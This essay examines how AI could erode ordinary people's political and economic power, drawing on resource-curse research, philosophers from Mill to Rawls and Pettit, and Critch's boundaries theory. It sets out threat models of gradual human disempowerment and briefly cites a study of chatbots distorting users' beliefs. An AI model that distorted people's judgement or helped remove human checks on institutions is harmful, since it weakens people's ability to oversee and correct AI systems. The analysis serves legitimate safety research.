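Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had reason to treat people fairly well because they have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Countries that needed skilled workers built schools, and countries that needed motivated soldiers had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a coup.

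AI could remove these needs one by one. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from workers. If a tenth of them go on strike for a year, the government loses about $7 billion, or 7% of its revenue. Now suppose revenue is $200 billion, with AI companies paying most of it and workers only $5 billion. The same strike costs the government 0.25% of its revenue. If AI also runs government offices and patrols the streets, a strike by public employees does little damage either.

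People could still vote, but elections might decide less. Politicians could rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would struggle to criticise decisions they couldn't follow, and an oversight board might need more AI to check the first AI's work.

Most of this could happen without anyone breaking the law.

| Step | Is it possible without an illegal act? |
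|---|---|
| Companies, governments and armies replace people with AI | Yes |
| Governments come to depend less on people's taxes, work and consent | Yes |
| Elections continue but decide less | Yes, if elected officials still sign the decisions |
| AI-run firms use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion | Yes, through lobbying and advertising, but not through bribery |
| Governments cut back civil liberties | Only if lawmakers change the law and the constitution allows it |

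People could lose political control even if every AI system follows its instructions. One system may collect taxes efficiently and another may lobby well for its client, while the government as a whole responds less to the public.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. Voters could try to regulate AI-run firms, but the firms could spend their growing profits on opposing regulation, as tobacco companies did for decades. An ideology that ruined its followers used to eventually run out of people to spread it, but AI could go on spreading it without them. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people become more dependent on a government that depends less on them.

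The argument's most uncertain premise is the historical one, that governments have served people because they needed workers and soldiers. Governments also serve people because of elections, laws and habit. If those matter more, AI will do less political damage.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their version of the argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of some resource-rich countries to be poorer or worse governed than others. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason and could weaken the second.

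A preference for human workers might not help much. Parents may want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide a similar share of revenue in other countries, Drago and Laine would see that as a sign that the curse had begun.

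They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil can run out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Irwin and colleagues conclude from the same comparison that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens.

### Do oil-rich countries stay autocratic?

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil helps autocratic governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

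The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spend generously, so fewer people demand a say. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that tested part of this idea. The "taxation" group monitored their officials more closely, but the "windfall" group did not. People may therefore pay less attention to how a government spends money that they don't feel came from them.

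Drago and Laine expect that governments will neglect people they no longer need, but under this explanation a government can also use its money to keep them content. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

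Eibl and Hertog think credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to share the wealth. Irwin and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that most people in states such as Oman live in abject poverty. Omanis gained far better public services without gaining control of their government, and something similar could happen to people in an AI-funded state. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

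### Does oil cause the problem?

Oil-rich countries might be autocratic for reasons other than oil, such as their history. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested this by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more autocratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the link between oil and democratization depends on the period. No country produced much oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of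 those with it.

This timing suggests that the money a government receives from oil matters more than the oil in the ground. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, reached a similar conclusion with better data on government revenue. If the same holds for AI, the effect on governments will depend on how much of their budget comes from AI companies, not just on how large those companies become. But companies that kept the profits could still use them to lobby.

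Autocracy could also lead to more oil production, but Ross thinks it more likely leads to less. Oil companies avoid unstable countries, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do.

Countries whose oil income shrinks provide a further test. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production had fallen for at least ten years, using a 0-to-1 democracy index that covers fair elections, voting rights and freedom of expression and association. Ten years after peak production, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic than before. After 15 years, their scores had risen by about 0.09 relative to the general trend among the oil producers.

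Scores were flat before the peak and started to rise soon after it. Government revenue fell, while pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive. This fits the idea that governments listen more when they need taxpayers again. But other events at the same time could explain these changes, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that a political resource curse exists, but they find substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises autocracies.

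### Why Norway stayed democratic

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and an active press. Its voters could insist that the oil money benefit everyone. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, found that the effect of oil varies between countries. According to Drago and Laine's summary of their results, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

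Guyana, like Norway, is an exception. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that the country's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts.

Ross reports mixed results for existing democracies. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies but harms poor ones. Local studies from countries including Brazil, India and the United States point to a subtler risk, since windfalls there helped elected local officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% increase in federal transfers also raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points.

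The evidence is therefore much stronger that outside money keeps autocracies in place than that it destroys established democracies. This is encouraging for existing democracies, but no oil state has ever been able to do without people entirely. Norway, for example, still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs people to staff its hospitals, offices and army. The history of oil states therefore doesn't show what would happen if AI made it possible to do without people.

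### Could people keep their influence without working?

Pensioners and young children produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend heavily on both. Pensioners are the more useful example because they vote, and politicians often avoid cutting pensions for fear of losing those votes. This is evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working.

But pensioners and children also have allies whose work the government needs. Workers want to protect the pensions they will later claim, and they want good schools for their children. If nobody's work mattered, pensioners and children would have no such allies. Their example shows that a society with many workers can protect people who don't work, which is easier than protecting everyone when nobody works.

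A stronger objection is that an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a banker's. If most people lost their jobs, most voters would share an interest in taxing AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians might come to rely on AI so heavily that they could not carry out what voters want, and that governments would have less to lose by weakening voting rights.

Rule-abiding AI would make some of these dangers less likely. If a president illegally cancelled an election, AI police would refuse to enforce the order, whereas human police might obey out of loyalty or fear. But if a legislature lawfully restricted protests, AI police would enforce the new law every time. Human officers sometimes refuse to enforce laws they consider unjust, so replacing them would remove a check on bad laws.

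AI could also help citizens directly. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use AI to read a 600-page planning proposal and find the clause that allows its building to be demolished. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that speak for people, and one reason 80,000 Hours gives for not prioritising the problem is that advanced AI may help solve it. The developer would probably have better AI, though, and the council would still need a reason to listen to the tenants.

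A final objection is that some people will remain in charge if AI does what its owners want. This is a good objection to the claim that AI systems would rule everyone, but a weaker one to the claim that most people would lose influence. Drago and Laine argue that most people would lose influence even if AI were perfectly obedient, because a few companies and governments would control it. Owners could also lose control in practice, like the company board that couldn't overrule its AI without falling behind competitors, although an owner without serious competitors would have more freedom to do so.

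### Models of political disempowerment

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how a government might lose the ability to overrule AI. In the simulation, officials keep responding to the latest crisis, so they neglect long-term problems and hand more decisions to faster AI systems. Experts leave or lose practice. Eventually too few people understand the systems well enough to challenge them, and rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution will pay.

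In the simulation, human capacity falls too far to recover within 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest AI decisions, and guaranteeing some attention to important but less visible problems, delays this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo suggests stronger protections, such as constitutionally protected budgets for preventing disasters and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions. The time estimates come from assumptions about how quickly skills fade and how institutions respond, not from observations of real governments. Researchers could check the model's central claim by testing whether officials who use AI get worse at spotting its mistakes.

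*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human influence from 0 to 1 but doesn't measure it. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, a country whose voters could still shut down a failing AI system and hire people to replace it would not be permanently disempowered.

People would also keep some of their leverage if AI progress stalled while governments still needed human soldiers and engineers.

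### Deferring to chatbots is a different problem

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for cases where the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked it to write their romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks higher than average.

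These results concern individual judgement, not political power. Someone who lets a chatbot write her love letters may still have a job, a vote and a union, and people could lose influence without ever using a chatbot if their government no longer needs their taxes. Sharma and colleagues make the same distinction, describing Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and structural. The two problems could be connected if people who relied too heavily on AI also made poor decisions as voters or officials.

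### Early evidence to look for

The clearest evidence for the argument would be governments paying less attention to the public as more of their revenue came from AI. Researchers could use Andersen and colleagues' method to compare countries before and after taxes on workers fell below, say, half of revenue. The argument would look much stronger if spending on schools fell, incumbents became harder to remove, and popular policies passed less often than in similar countries. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the complexity of laws and how much AI contributes to legal and policy decisions.

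If workers' share of income and taxes fell sharply in a country but voters could still force through policies that AI companies opposed, that would be evidence against the idea that losing economic weight costs people political control. It would be especially reassuring if officials regularly rejected AI recommendations and replaced systems the public disliked.

Researchers could test one part of the argument now by adapting the Indonesian experiment. They could tell some residents that their own taxes pay for a local service and others that a levy on AI companies pays for it, then see which group checks more carefully how officials spend the money.

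The larger effects may take much longer to appear. Ross found that short-term changes in oil revenue had no consistent effect on democracy, but that high revenue sustained over many years did have one. A few years of healthy elections after an AI boom would therefore be weak evidence about the long run.

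## Is it wrong to destroy someone's bargaining power while respecting their property?

Most philosophers who have written about competition would say that an AI firm does not wrong a tax preparer by winning her clients with a lower price. They disagree about what follows if nearly everyone ends up in her position. Some would see nothing wrong with that either, as long as every trade was voluntary. Others think governments or owners would owe people something even if no AI firm had cheated anyone.

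The disagreement depends on the difference between harming people and wronging them. People are harmed if they end up worse off than some baseline, such as their life last year or their life in a world without AI. They are wronged if others fail to give them what they are owed. A surgeon who cures a patient against her will wrongs her but may not harm her. When an applicant gets a job because he is better qualified, he harms the runner-up without wronging her.

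The tax preparer from the earlier example loses 90 of her 100 clients to an AI firm, but most people still have jobs. In the general case, AI firms have won nearly all customers and jobs the same way. Nobody has broken a promise or taken anyone's belongings, but hardly anyone can do work that others need.

### Mill and Nozick on losing to a competitor

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill says that people who succeed in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefit from the losers' wasted effort and disappointment. He holds that the losers still have no legal or moral right to protection from this kind of loss, and that society should step in only if the winners used force, fraud or treachery. The AI firm used none of these, so Mill would say it did not wrong the preparer.

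But Mill defends open competition because it serves the general interest. He calls trade "a social act" and accepts that society may in principle regulate it. He opposes most restrictions on trade because they fail to achieve their aims, and says this argument is separate from his argument for individual liberty. If AI competition made most people poorer, his defence of competition would no longer apply. To rely on it, supporters of AI competition would have to show that people gained overall, perhaps because cheap goods and public payments more than made up for their lost wages.

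In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defends competition by appealing to rights instead of results. He thought the state should do little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. In his theory, people's holdings are just if they acquired them justly and every later transfer was voluntary.

Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with whatever you consider a fair share. Over a season, a million fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain, and he ends up with $250,000. The fans had a right to spend their money as they liked, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Nozick therefore thinks nobody can complain of injustice. He concludes that a government could preserve the original distribution only by constantly interfering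 with people's choices.

The preparer's clients also spent their own money as they liked. Nozick adds that competing with a seller does not worsen the seller's position in any sense that limits property rights. He also doesn't think that people have a right to a say in every decision that affects them. For example, the conductor Arturo Toscanini led an orchestra that depended on his fame. His retirement would have forced most of the musicians into worse jobs, but they had no right to vote on it.

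Chamberlain's example is less convincing as a model of the general case. The people who stayed at home could still earn a living the next day, whereas the preparer can no longer earn one with the desk and computer she still owns. Nozick mentions in a footnote that a transfer might change other people's options, and responds by asking what if the two parties had used their property in the same way without trading.

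Nozick also considers a worker, Z, who must work or starve because other people's choices have left Z no better option. If those people all acted within their rights, he counts Z's decision to work as voluntary. He summarizes his theory as "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen." Under this theory, someone whom nobody chooses would generally have only the property she already owns and whatever others decided to give her.

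Nozick would object to one way of making money from the preparer's weakness. Suppose an AI firm offers to stay out of her town for $5,000. If it planned to open there only so that it could sell its absence, she would be paying for what she would have had anyway if the firm didn't exist. Nozick compares such deals to blackmail and says the seller may charge only for what it gives up, which here is nothing. But if the firm really wants to open, she would be buying something of value. She would be better off if the firm didn't exist, but Nozick doesn't think that is enough to show the firm has treated her unfairly.

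### Why land and energy are different

Nozick sets a stricter limit on who may own natural resources. He adapts it from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who wrote that people who claim unowned land should leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick's weaker version of this Lockean proviso allows people to take something out of common use only if those who can no longer use it are no worse off as a result or are compensated.

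For example, nobody may buy up all the water holes in a desert, or claim the only one and charge whatever he likes. If every other water hole dries up, the owner of the last one loses the right to set any price he wants. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because patients who can't afford it are no worse off than if he had never made it.

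These examples help explain why it is harder to defend outbidding people for land than undercutting their wages. The preparer's income depended on business her clients never owed her, and an AI firm that sells cheap tax returns gives them another option. But nobody made the land, and if no one owned it, she would be free to sleep or grow food on it. An owner's rights take that freedom away, and a firm that buys the last affordable land in the region uses those rights to keep her off it.

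Energy is partly natural and partly man-made. A company that builds a solar farm in an empty desert resembles the medical researcher, but one that buys all the power from a region's existing dams is more like the owner of the water hole. Nozick adds that the owner's position would be different if his own special precautions had saved the water hole. A company that built its own power station before a shortage might likewise have a stronger claim to charge what it wanted.

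Many AI firms could break the proviso together even if none of them bought everything. According to Nozick, owners may not use their property, "in coordination with others or independently of them", in a way that leaves people below the baseline. But his baseline is very low. It is how well off people would be if natural resources had stayed in common use, without the extra wealth that private property makes possible. A household whose electricity bill has tripled is still much better off than that. The proviso would probably apply only in a catastrophe, for example if tenants had nowhere to live and no way to get food.

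Nozick doubted that a free market would ever break the proviso, partly because a scarce resource gets more expensive as one buyer acquires more of it. This reason is much weaker if AI firms earn so much from land and power that they can outbid everyone else even at very high prices.

### Cohen's objection to Nozick's baseline

In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen asks why common use should be the only comparison. He imagines two people, A and B, who live off land that neither owns. A then claims the land, organises the work and pays B a wage. The table adds numbers to Cohen's example, in bushels of wheat a year.

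| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the land | 10 | 10 |
| A claims it | 14 | 11 |
| B claims it and organises the work as well as A | 11 | 14 |
| B claims it and organises the work better than A | 15 | 12 |

Nozick's proviso lets A claim the land because B gets 11 bushels instead of 10. But B would have got 14 by claiming it first, and may have held back only out of consideration for A. Cohen sees no reason why B should have to accept a rule of first come, first served. In the last row, both would be better off if B ran the farm, yet the proviso still lets A keep B out.

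Cohen also asks what would have happened if A and B had owned the land jointly from the start. B could then have refused permission and bargained for more than 11 bushels. A's claim therefore deprives B of a veto, which Nozick's comparison leaves out, as well as the free use of the land. Cohen points out that Nozick assumes the land originally belonged to nobody but doesn't argue for this assumption. He also finds it extraordinary that libertarians, who care so much about running one's own life, give so little attention to what B loses by having to take orders from A.

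*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a chapter from a 2023 book by the philosopher Jesse Spafford, counts lost bargaining power as a loss. Spafford asks how people would have fared if the owner had never existed, which is close to Mohseni's no-interaction baseline. Suppose a hotel would pay you not to fish in an unowned lake. A company then claims the lake and bans fishing, so the hotel no longer needs to pay you. You are worse off than if the company had never existed, so the company can't become the lake's owner under Spafford's version of the proviso.

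This version is so strict that almost nobody could own any natural resource, which few libertarians would accept. It also does little to help the tax preparer, because it limits what people can claim as property, whereas the AI firm took away her bargaining power by making her clients a better offer.

Some libertarians reject the proviso. *Self Ownership, World Ownership, Initial Acquisition* defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that people may claim unowned things without meeting any such condition. It also replies that B's freedom is empty only in Cohen's peculiar case, where just two people exist and one owns everything. In a normal economy, B could leave A and work for someone else. But if no other owner needs B's work, having thousands of them to choose from would not help B much.

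### Equal shares of natural resources

Left-libertarians accept Nozick's view that people own themselves. According to *Left Libertarianism* (Fried 2015), they also think that people own the products of their labour but have no right to a disproportionate share of external resources. The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so anyone who holds more owes the difference to everyone else.

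With equal shares, people would gain when AI firms bid up the price of land. Suppose a valley has 100 residents and 100 acres, and each resident receives the rent from one acre but needs only half an acre to live on.

| | Rent of $1,000 an acre | Rent of $10,000 an acre |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the half acre she lives on | $500 | $5,000 |
| Her equal share of the rent | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| What she has left | $500 | $5,000 |

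Without a share of the rent, the same resident would have to find another $4,500 a year and might have to leave. Left-libertarians can therefore allow AI firms to outbid people for land, as long as everyone gets a share of what the firms pay. But the preparer would get nothing extra for losing her clients, because their custom is not a natural resource.

In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka goes further and argues that shares should give people equal opportunities for a good life, so those who can earn less should receive more. He imagines an island where disabled residents own the beaches and able-bodied residents own the farmland. The farmers pay with food to visit the beaches. Nobody has to help anyone against their will, and the two groups do equally well.

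If people owned most of the land and AI firms wanted to use it, people could live in the same way without any skills to sell. But like the residents who own the beaches, they would rely on others to keep wanting what they own. Robots that could work just as well at sea or in space might not need to rent people's land.

Equal shares might not stay equal for long, either. Cohen concedes that differences in talent and luck would lead to large inequalities among self-owning people who started with equal resources. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, makes the same point in reply to him, arguing that dividing the earth equally would produce a form of libertarianism, not socialism. Inequality could grow much faster with AI firms in the market. The shares would also be small if, as Trammell and Patel estimate, natural resources earn no more than about 5% of all income.

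### Does justice depend on being useful?

Some philosophers think that justice consists of rules people follow because everyone gains from them. On this view, people who lose their bargaining power could lose their property rights as well as their clients. In *Of Justice*, part of a 1751 book, David Hume argues that property rules exist only because they are useful. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we should treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and they could have no property rights against us. He writes that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

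David Gauthier develops a modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where morality is an agreement that rational, self-interested people would make for mutual benefit. People who can't contribute to that benefit fall outside the agreement. Gauthier's own Lockean proviso forbids people to improve their position by worsening someone else's. The AI firm seems to pass this test, because it would have done just as well if the preparer had never been in business.

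Hume and Gauthier would both say that the preparer keeps her rights as long as she lives in a society that benefits from her cooperation, but that those rights don't include keeping her clients. If AI outcompeted people in general, they would come to resemble Hume's weak creatures. Rule-abiding AI would still respect their property, but justice wouldn't require it to, and an AI that took everything they owned might be cruel without being unjust. This is hard to accept because it means that people would have less right to complain as they lost more power.

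In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan rejects the idea that justice depends on contribution. If it did, we would owe no justice to people whose disabilities prevent them from ever contributing. He argues that people can have rights because of traits such as having needs or being able to make choices. On this view, losing a job does not weaken anyone's claim to justice.

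Buchanan also points out that whether people can contribute depends on how their society organises work. Someone who cannot read may be fully productive in a farming village but almost unemployable in an office economy. Choosing between such arrangements is itself a question of justice, so a society can't choose one that excludes people and then deny them any claims because they contribute nothing. The same argument would apply to a society that decided to let AI firms replace everyone.

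Hume may still be right about how self-interested parties would treat people without bargaining power, as Mohseni's model also suggests. But predicting this treatment doesn't show that it would be fair.

Hume is also less protective of property than Nozick when people are starving. He says the strict rules of justice lapse in a famine or after a shipwreck, and governments may open private granaries without the owners' consent. The authorities in Bengal protected the food shops instead. If AI firms outbid people for food, a government could override the firms' property rights under Hume's argument, at least if the hungry still counted as members of society.

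### Can fair trades produce an unfair society?

In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, the philosopher John Rawls argues that even if every agreement is fair when people make it, many such agreements can gradually concentrate wealth and opportunity until people no longer deal with each other on fair terms. He therefore thinks a theory of justice should start with the basic structure of society, meaning how its main institutions fit together and divide the advantages of cooperation.

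Rawls doesn't blame the people who make the agreements. None of the preparer's 90 clients could have foreseen or prevented the combined effect of millions of similar choices. He therefore gives individuals simple rules, such as keeping contracts and not committing fraud, and makes institutions responsible for restoring fair conditions through taxes, schools and limits on inheritance. An AI firm could follow all the rules for individuals while the government wronged its citizens by failing to restore those conditions.

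Rawls works out what conditions are fair by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents or place in society. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes this as a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", which prevents anyone from designing principles to suit themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought people would choose equal basic liberties, fair opportunities for education and employment, and a guaranteed minimum of income and wealth. Someone who didn't know whether they would own an AI company or prepare taxes for a living would be unlikely to accept rules that left tax preparers with nothing.

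The minimum would help the preparer but would not bring her clients back. In the general case, it might not be enough. Rawls wanted people to have the means to keep their self-respect and a fair chance to compete for positions of power. A society could fail to provide these if everyone received an income but only a few owners made the important decisions.

Rawls held that we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, and people do not lose that ability when AI takes their jobs. This answers Buchanan's objection to theories based on contribution, which might seem to apply to Rawls too because he usually describes society as a system of cooperation among people who contribute throughout their lives.

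Nozick replies that background institutions need their own justification if they do not arise from people's voluntary choices. He also objects that taxing earnings forces some people to work for others. Cohen admits that the idea behind this objection, self-ownership, is powerful even for people on the left. Many of them hesitate when he asks whether the state could hold a lottery and take one eye from each loser to give to blind people.

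This objection is weaker when AI does the work. A tax on a robot's output doesn't make any person work longer or give up part of their body. The robot's owners can still object that they bought it with their own money, and Nozick would agree with them. But a tax on property is a less serious intrusion than a claim on someone's labour. The objection would become stronger again if AI systems were persons with a right to what they produce.

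### Domination and exploitation

People can also lose their freedom without losing any income. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but he is not free, because he depends on his master's goodwill.

Suppose the owner of an AI company pays every resident of a town $30,000 a year and can stop at any time. The owner has never threatened anyone, but residents may hesitate to criticise the company. Pettit would say they are already unfree. If they had a legal right to the same $30,000, enforceable in court, they would be much freer.

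So the AI firm does not dominate the preparer just by taking her clients, since it has no special control over what she does next. Pettit has also compared the unplanned results of many people's trades to the natural environment, which can limit people's options without dominating them. On his view, the general loss of jobs would become domination when people had to rely on particular owners or officials who could cut them off.

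Libertarians would answer that depending on someone does not give you a claim against them. Nozick imagines lending your bus to a group of people for a year. They organise their lives around it, but they have no right to keep it when you return. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the borrowers end up where they were before the loan, whereas people who lost their jobs to AI and then had their payments stopped would be worse off than before AI arrived.

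A deal can also be unfair even when both sides gain and agree to it. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer judges a deal's fairness by comparing its price with the price in a competitive market. Suppose the preparer will lose her home unless she finds a job this week. If several employers were competing to hire her, they would pay $15 an hour, but the only employer hiring in her town is an AI firm. It knows her rent is overdue and offers her $8. She is better off accepting, but on Wertheimer's account the firm exploits her by using her desperation to pay less than the competitive wage.

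Now suppose competition from AI has pushed the wage for her work down to about $1.70 an hour everywhere, as in the earlier example. An employer who paid her $1.70 would not be exploiting her by Wertheimer's test, even though she couldn't live on it. We can use the test to identify an employer who takes advantage of one person's weakness, but not to identify a fall in the value of everyone's work.

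Nozick saw no compelling theory of a just price and left it to the two sides to divide the gains. A related objection is that the firm had no duty to hire the preparer. If the firm is allowed to leave her with nothing, it seems odd to say that it wrongs her by offering $8, which she prefers. Wertheimer takes this puzzle seriously and separates whether a deal is unfair from whether the law should forbid it. A ban on low offers would make her worse off if it led the firm to hire nobody.

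### Which facts would change the verdict?

None of these views implies that the preparer has a right to keep her clients or that the AI firm owes her compensation just for winning them. The views differ about the general case, where their answers depend on whether people can get enough to live on, rely on a few owners, and agreed to the rules.

| View | People can't get enough to live on | People depend on a few owners | People freely agreed to the rules |
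|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | The government may step in, because competition no longer serves the general interest | It may regulate the owners if that gives better results | Makes little difference if the results are bad |
| Nozick | A wrong only if other people's property leaves them below his low baseline | No wrong, except in cases like the last water hole | Removes most complaints |
| Steiner and Otsuka | A wrong if they never received their fair share of natural resources | No wrong if the original shares were fair | Removes complaints from those who agreed |
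| Hume and Gauthier | Not unjust to people who have lost all power to help or harm others | Could cost them their claims to justice | Binding only while both sides gain |
| Buchanan | A wrong, whether or not they contribute | Does not weaken their claims | Does not make basic rights depend on contribution |
| Rawls | A wrong by the society that allows it | A wrong if it undermines equal liberty or fair opportunity | Counts only if the terms were fair |
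| Pettit | Makes domination much more likely | A wrong if the owners can act as they please | Not enough unless people can still challenge the rules |
| Wertheimer | Not exploitation if they get the competitive price | Exploitation if the owners use it to get better terms | Does not make an unfair price fair |

More of these verdicts would change if people went hungry than if they only lost their jobs. If people lost their jobs but had plenty to live on and secure rights to it, Mill, Nozick and the left-libertarians might find nothing wrong, while Rawls and Pettit would still ask who held power. If people could not afford food or housing, even Nozick's proviso might apply, and most of the other views would support some kind of public help.

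Whether this is wrong also depends on what people agreed to, and for how long. Voters who chose an AI economy after hearing the risks would have a weaker complaint than people who never had a choice, but their children would not have agreed to anything. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom once to give up all of it. A vote to hand over economic power permanently would raise a similar problem. If voters kept the power to change the rules, they could correct a mistake.

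## Can theories of boundaries detect this kind of loss?

Current theories of boundaries could detect an AI that broke into someone's home or tampered with her brain, but not one that took all her customers by charging less. This matters because some AI safety researchers hope to make AI safe by having it respect people's boundaries, and an AI could do that perfectly and still outcompete everyone.

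### Critch's definition of a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) counts skin, cell membranes, the fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall and a national border as boundaries of living systems. A later post, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, makes the idea mathematical by dividing the world into four parts.

| Part | For the tax preparer |
|---|---|
| Interior (V, for "viscera") | Her organs, thoughts and plans |
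| Active boundary (A) | What she says, types and does |
| Passive boundary (P) | What she sees, hears and feels |
| Environment (E) | Her clients, the AI firm and everything else |

To count as a living system, something must have a boundary that roughly separates its interior from the rest of the world. The active part of the boundary carries influence outwards, and the passive part carries it inwards. The interior and boundary must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going. For a person, those decisions include eating, avoiding traffic and seeing a doctor.

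If the boundary were perfect, the environment could affect the interior only through the passive boundary. Critch calls influence that bypasses it infiltration and measures it at each moment t:

Infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one thing by observing another. The terms after the vertical bar are what we already know, in this case the preparer's current body, thoughts, actions and perceptions. Infiltration is how much better we could predict her next moment by also observing the rest of the world.

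For example, a stranger might flip a coin and, if it lands heads, secretly send a signal into a woman's brain that changes her mood without affecting her senses. Someone who knew her current state completely could predict whether her mood will change only by also knowing how the coin landed, so infiltration is one bit. If the stranger instead tells her how the coin landed, the news reaches her ears before it affects her brain, so infiltration is zero.

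Critch leaves open how to combine these scores over time. If the signal is possible at only one moment in 1,000, the average score is 0.001 bits and the maximum is one bit, so a limit on the average could still allow an AI to make a rare but serious intrusion.

Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. Two single-celled organisms called paramecia may open their membranes to exchange DNA. Critch sees no violation if each opens up through its own decision process. Similarly, surgery crosses a patient's boundary without violating it if the patient agrees.

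Critch prefers boundaries to preferences as a basis for AI safety because outsiders can often observe boundaries, at least in principle, by measuring how information flows. Different parties might therefore agree on where a boundary lies even if they want different things. Critch also suspects that groups of living systems tend to develop rules for respecting boundaries, but calls this speculation.

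### Objections to Markov blankets

Critch's boundary is an approximate version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside.

Such a blanket is hard to draw around something that moves. Suppose we divide a meadow into small regions of space and time, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it sees. A standard Markov blanket is a fixed set of these regions. If it surrounds both possible landing places, it contains some empty air, and if it surrounds only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the hop.

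*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) offers a way around this. Its algorithm labels each small piece of a system as interior, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging metal balls. This partly answers the objection in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (Nave, 2022) that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries and so have no stable Markov blankets, though a simulated cell is much simpler than a person.

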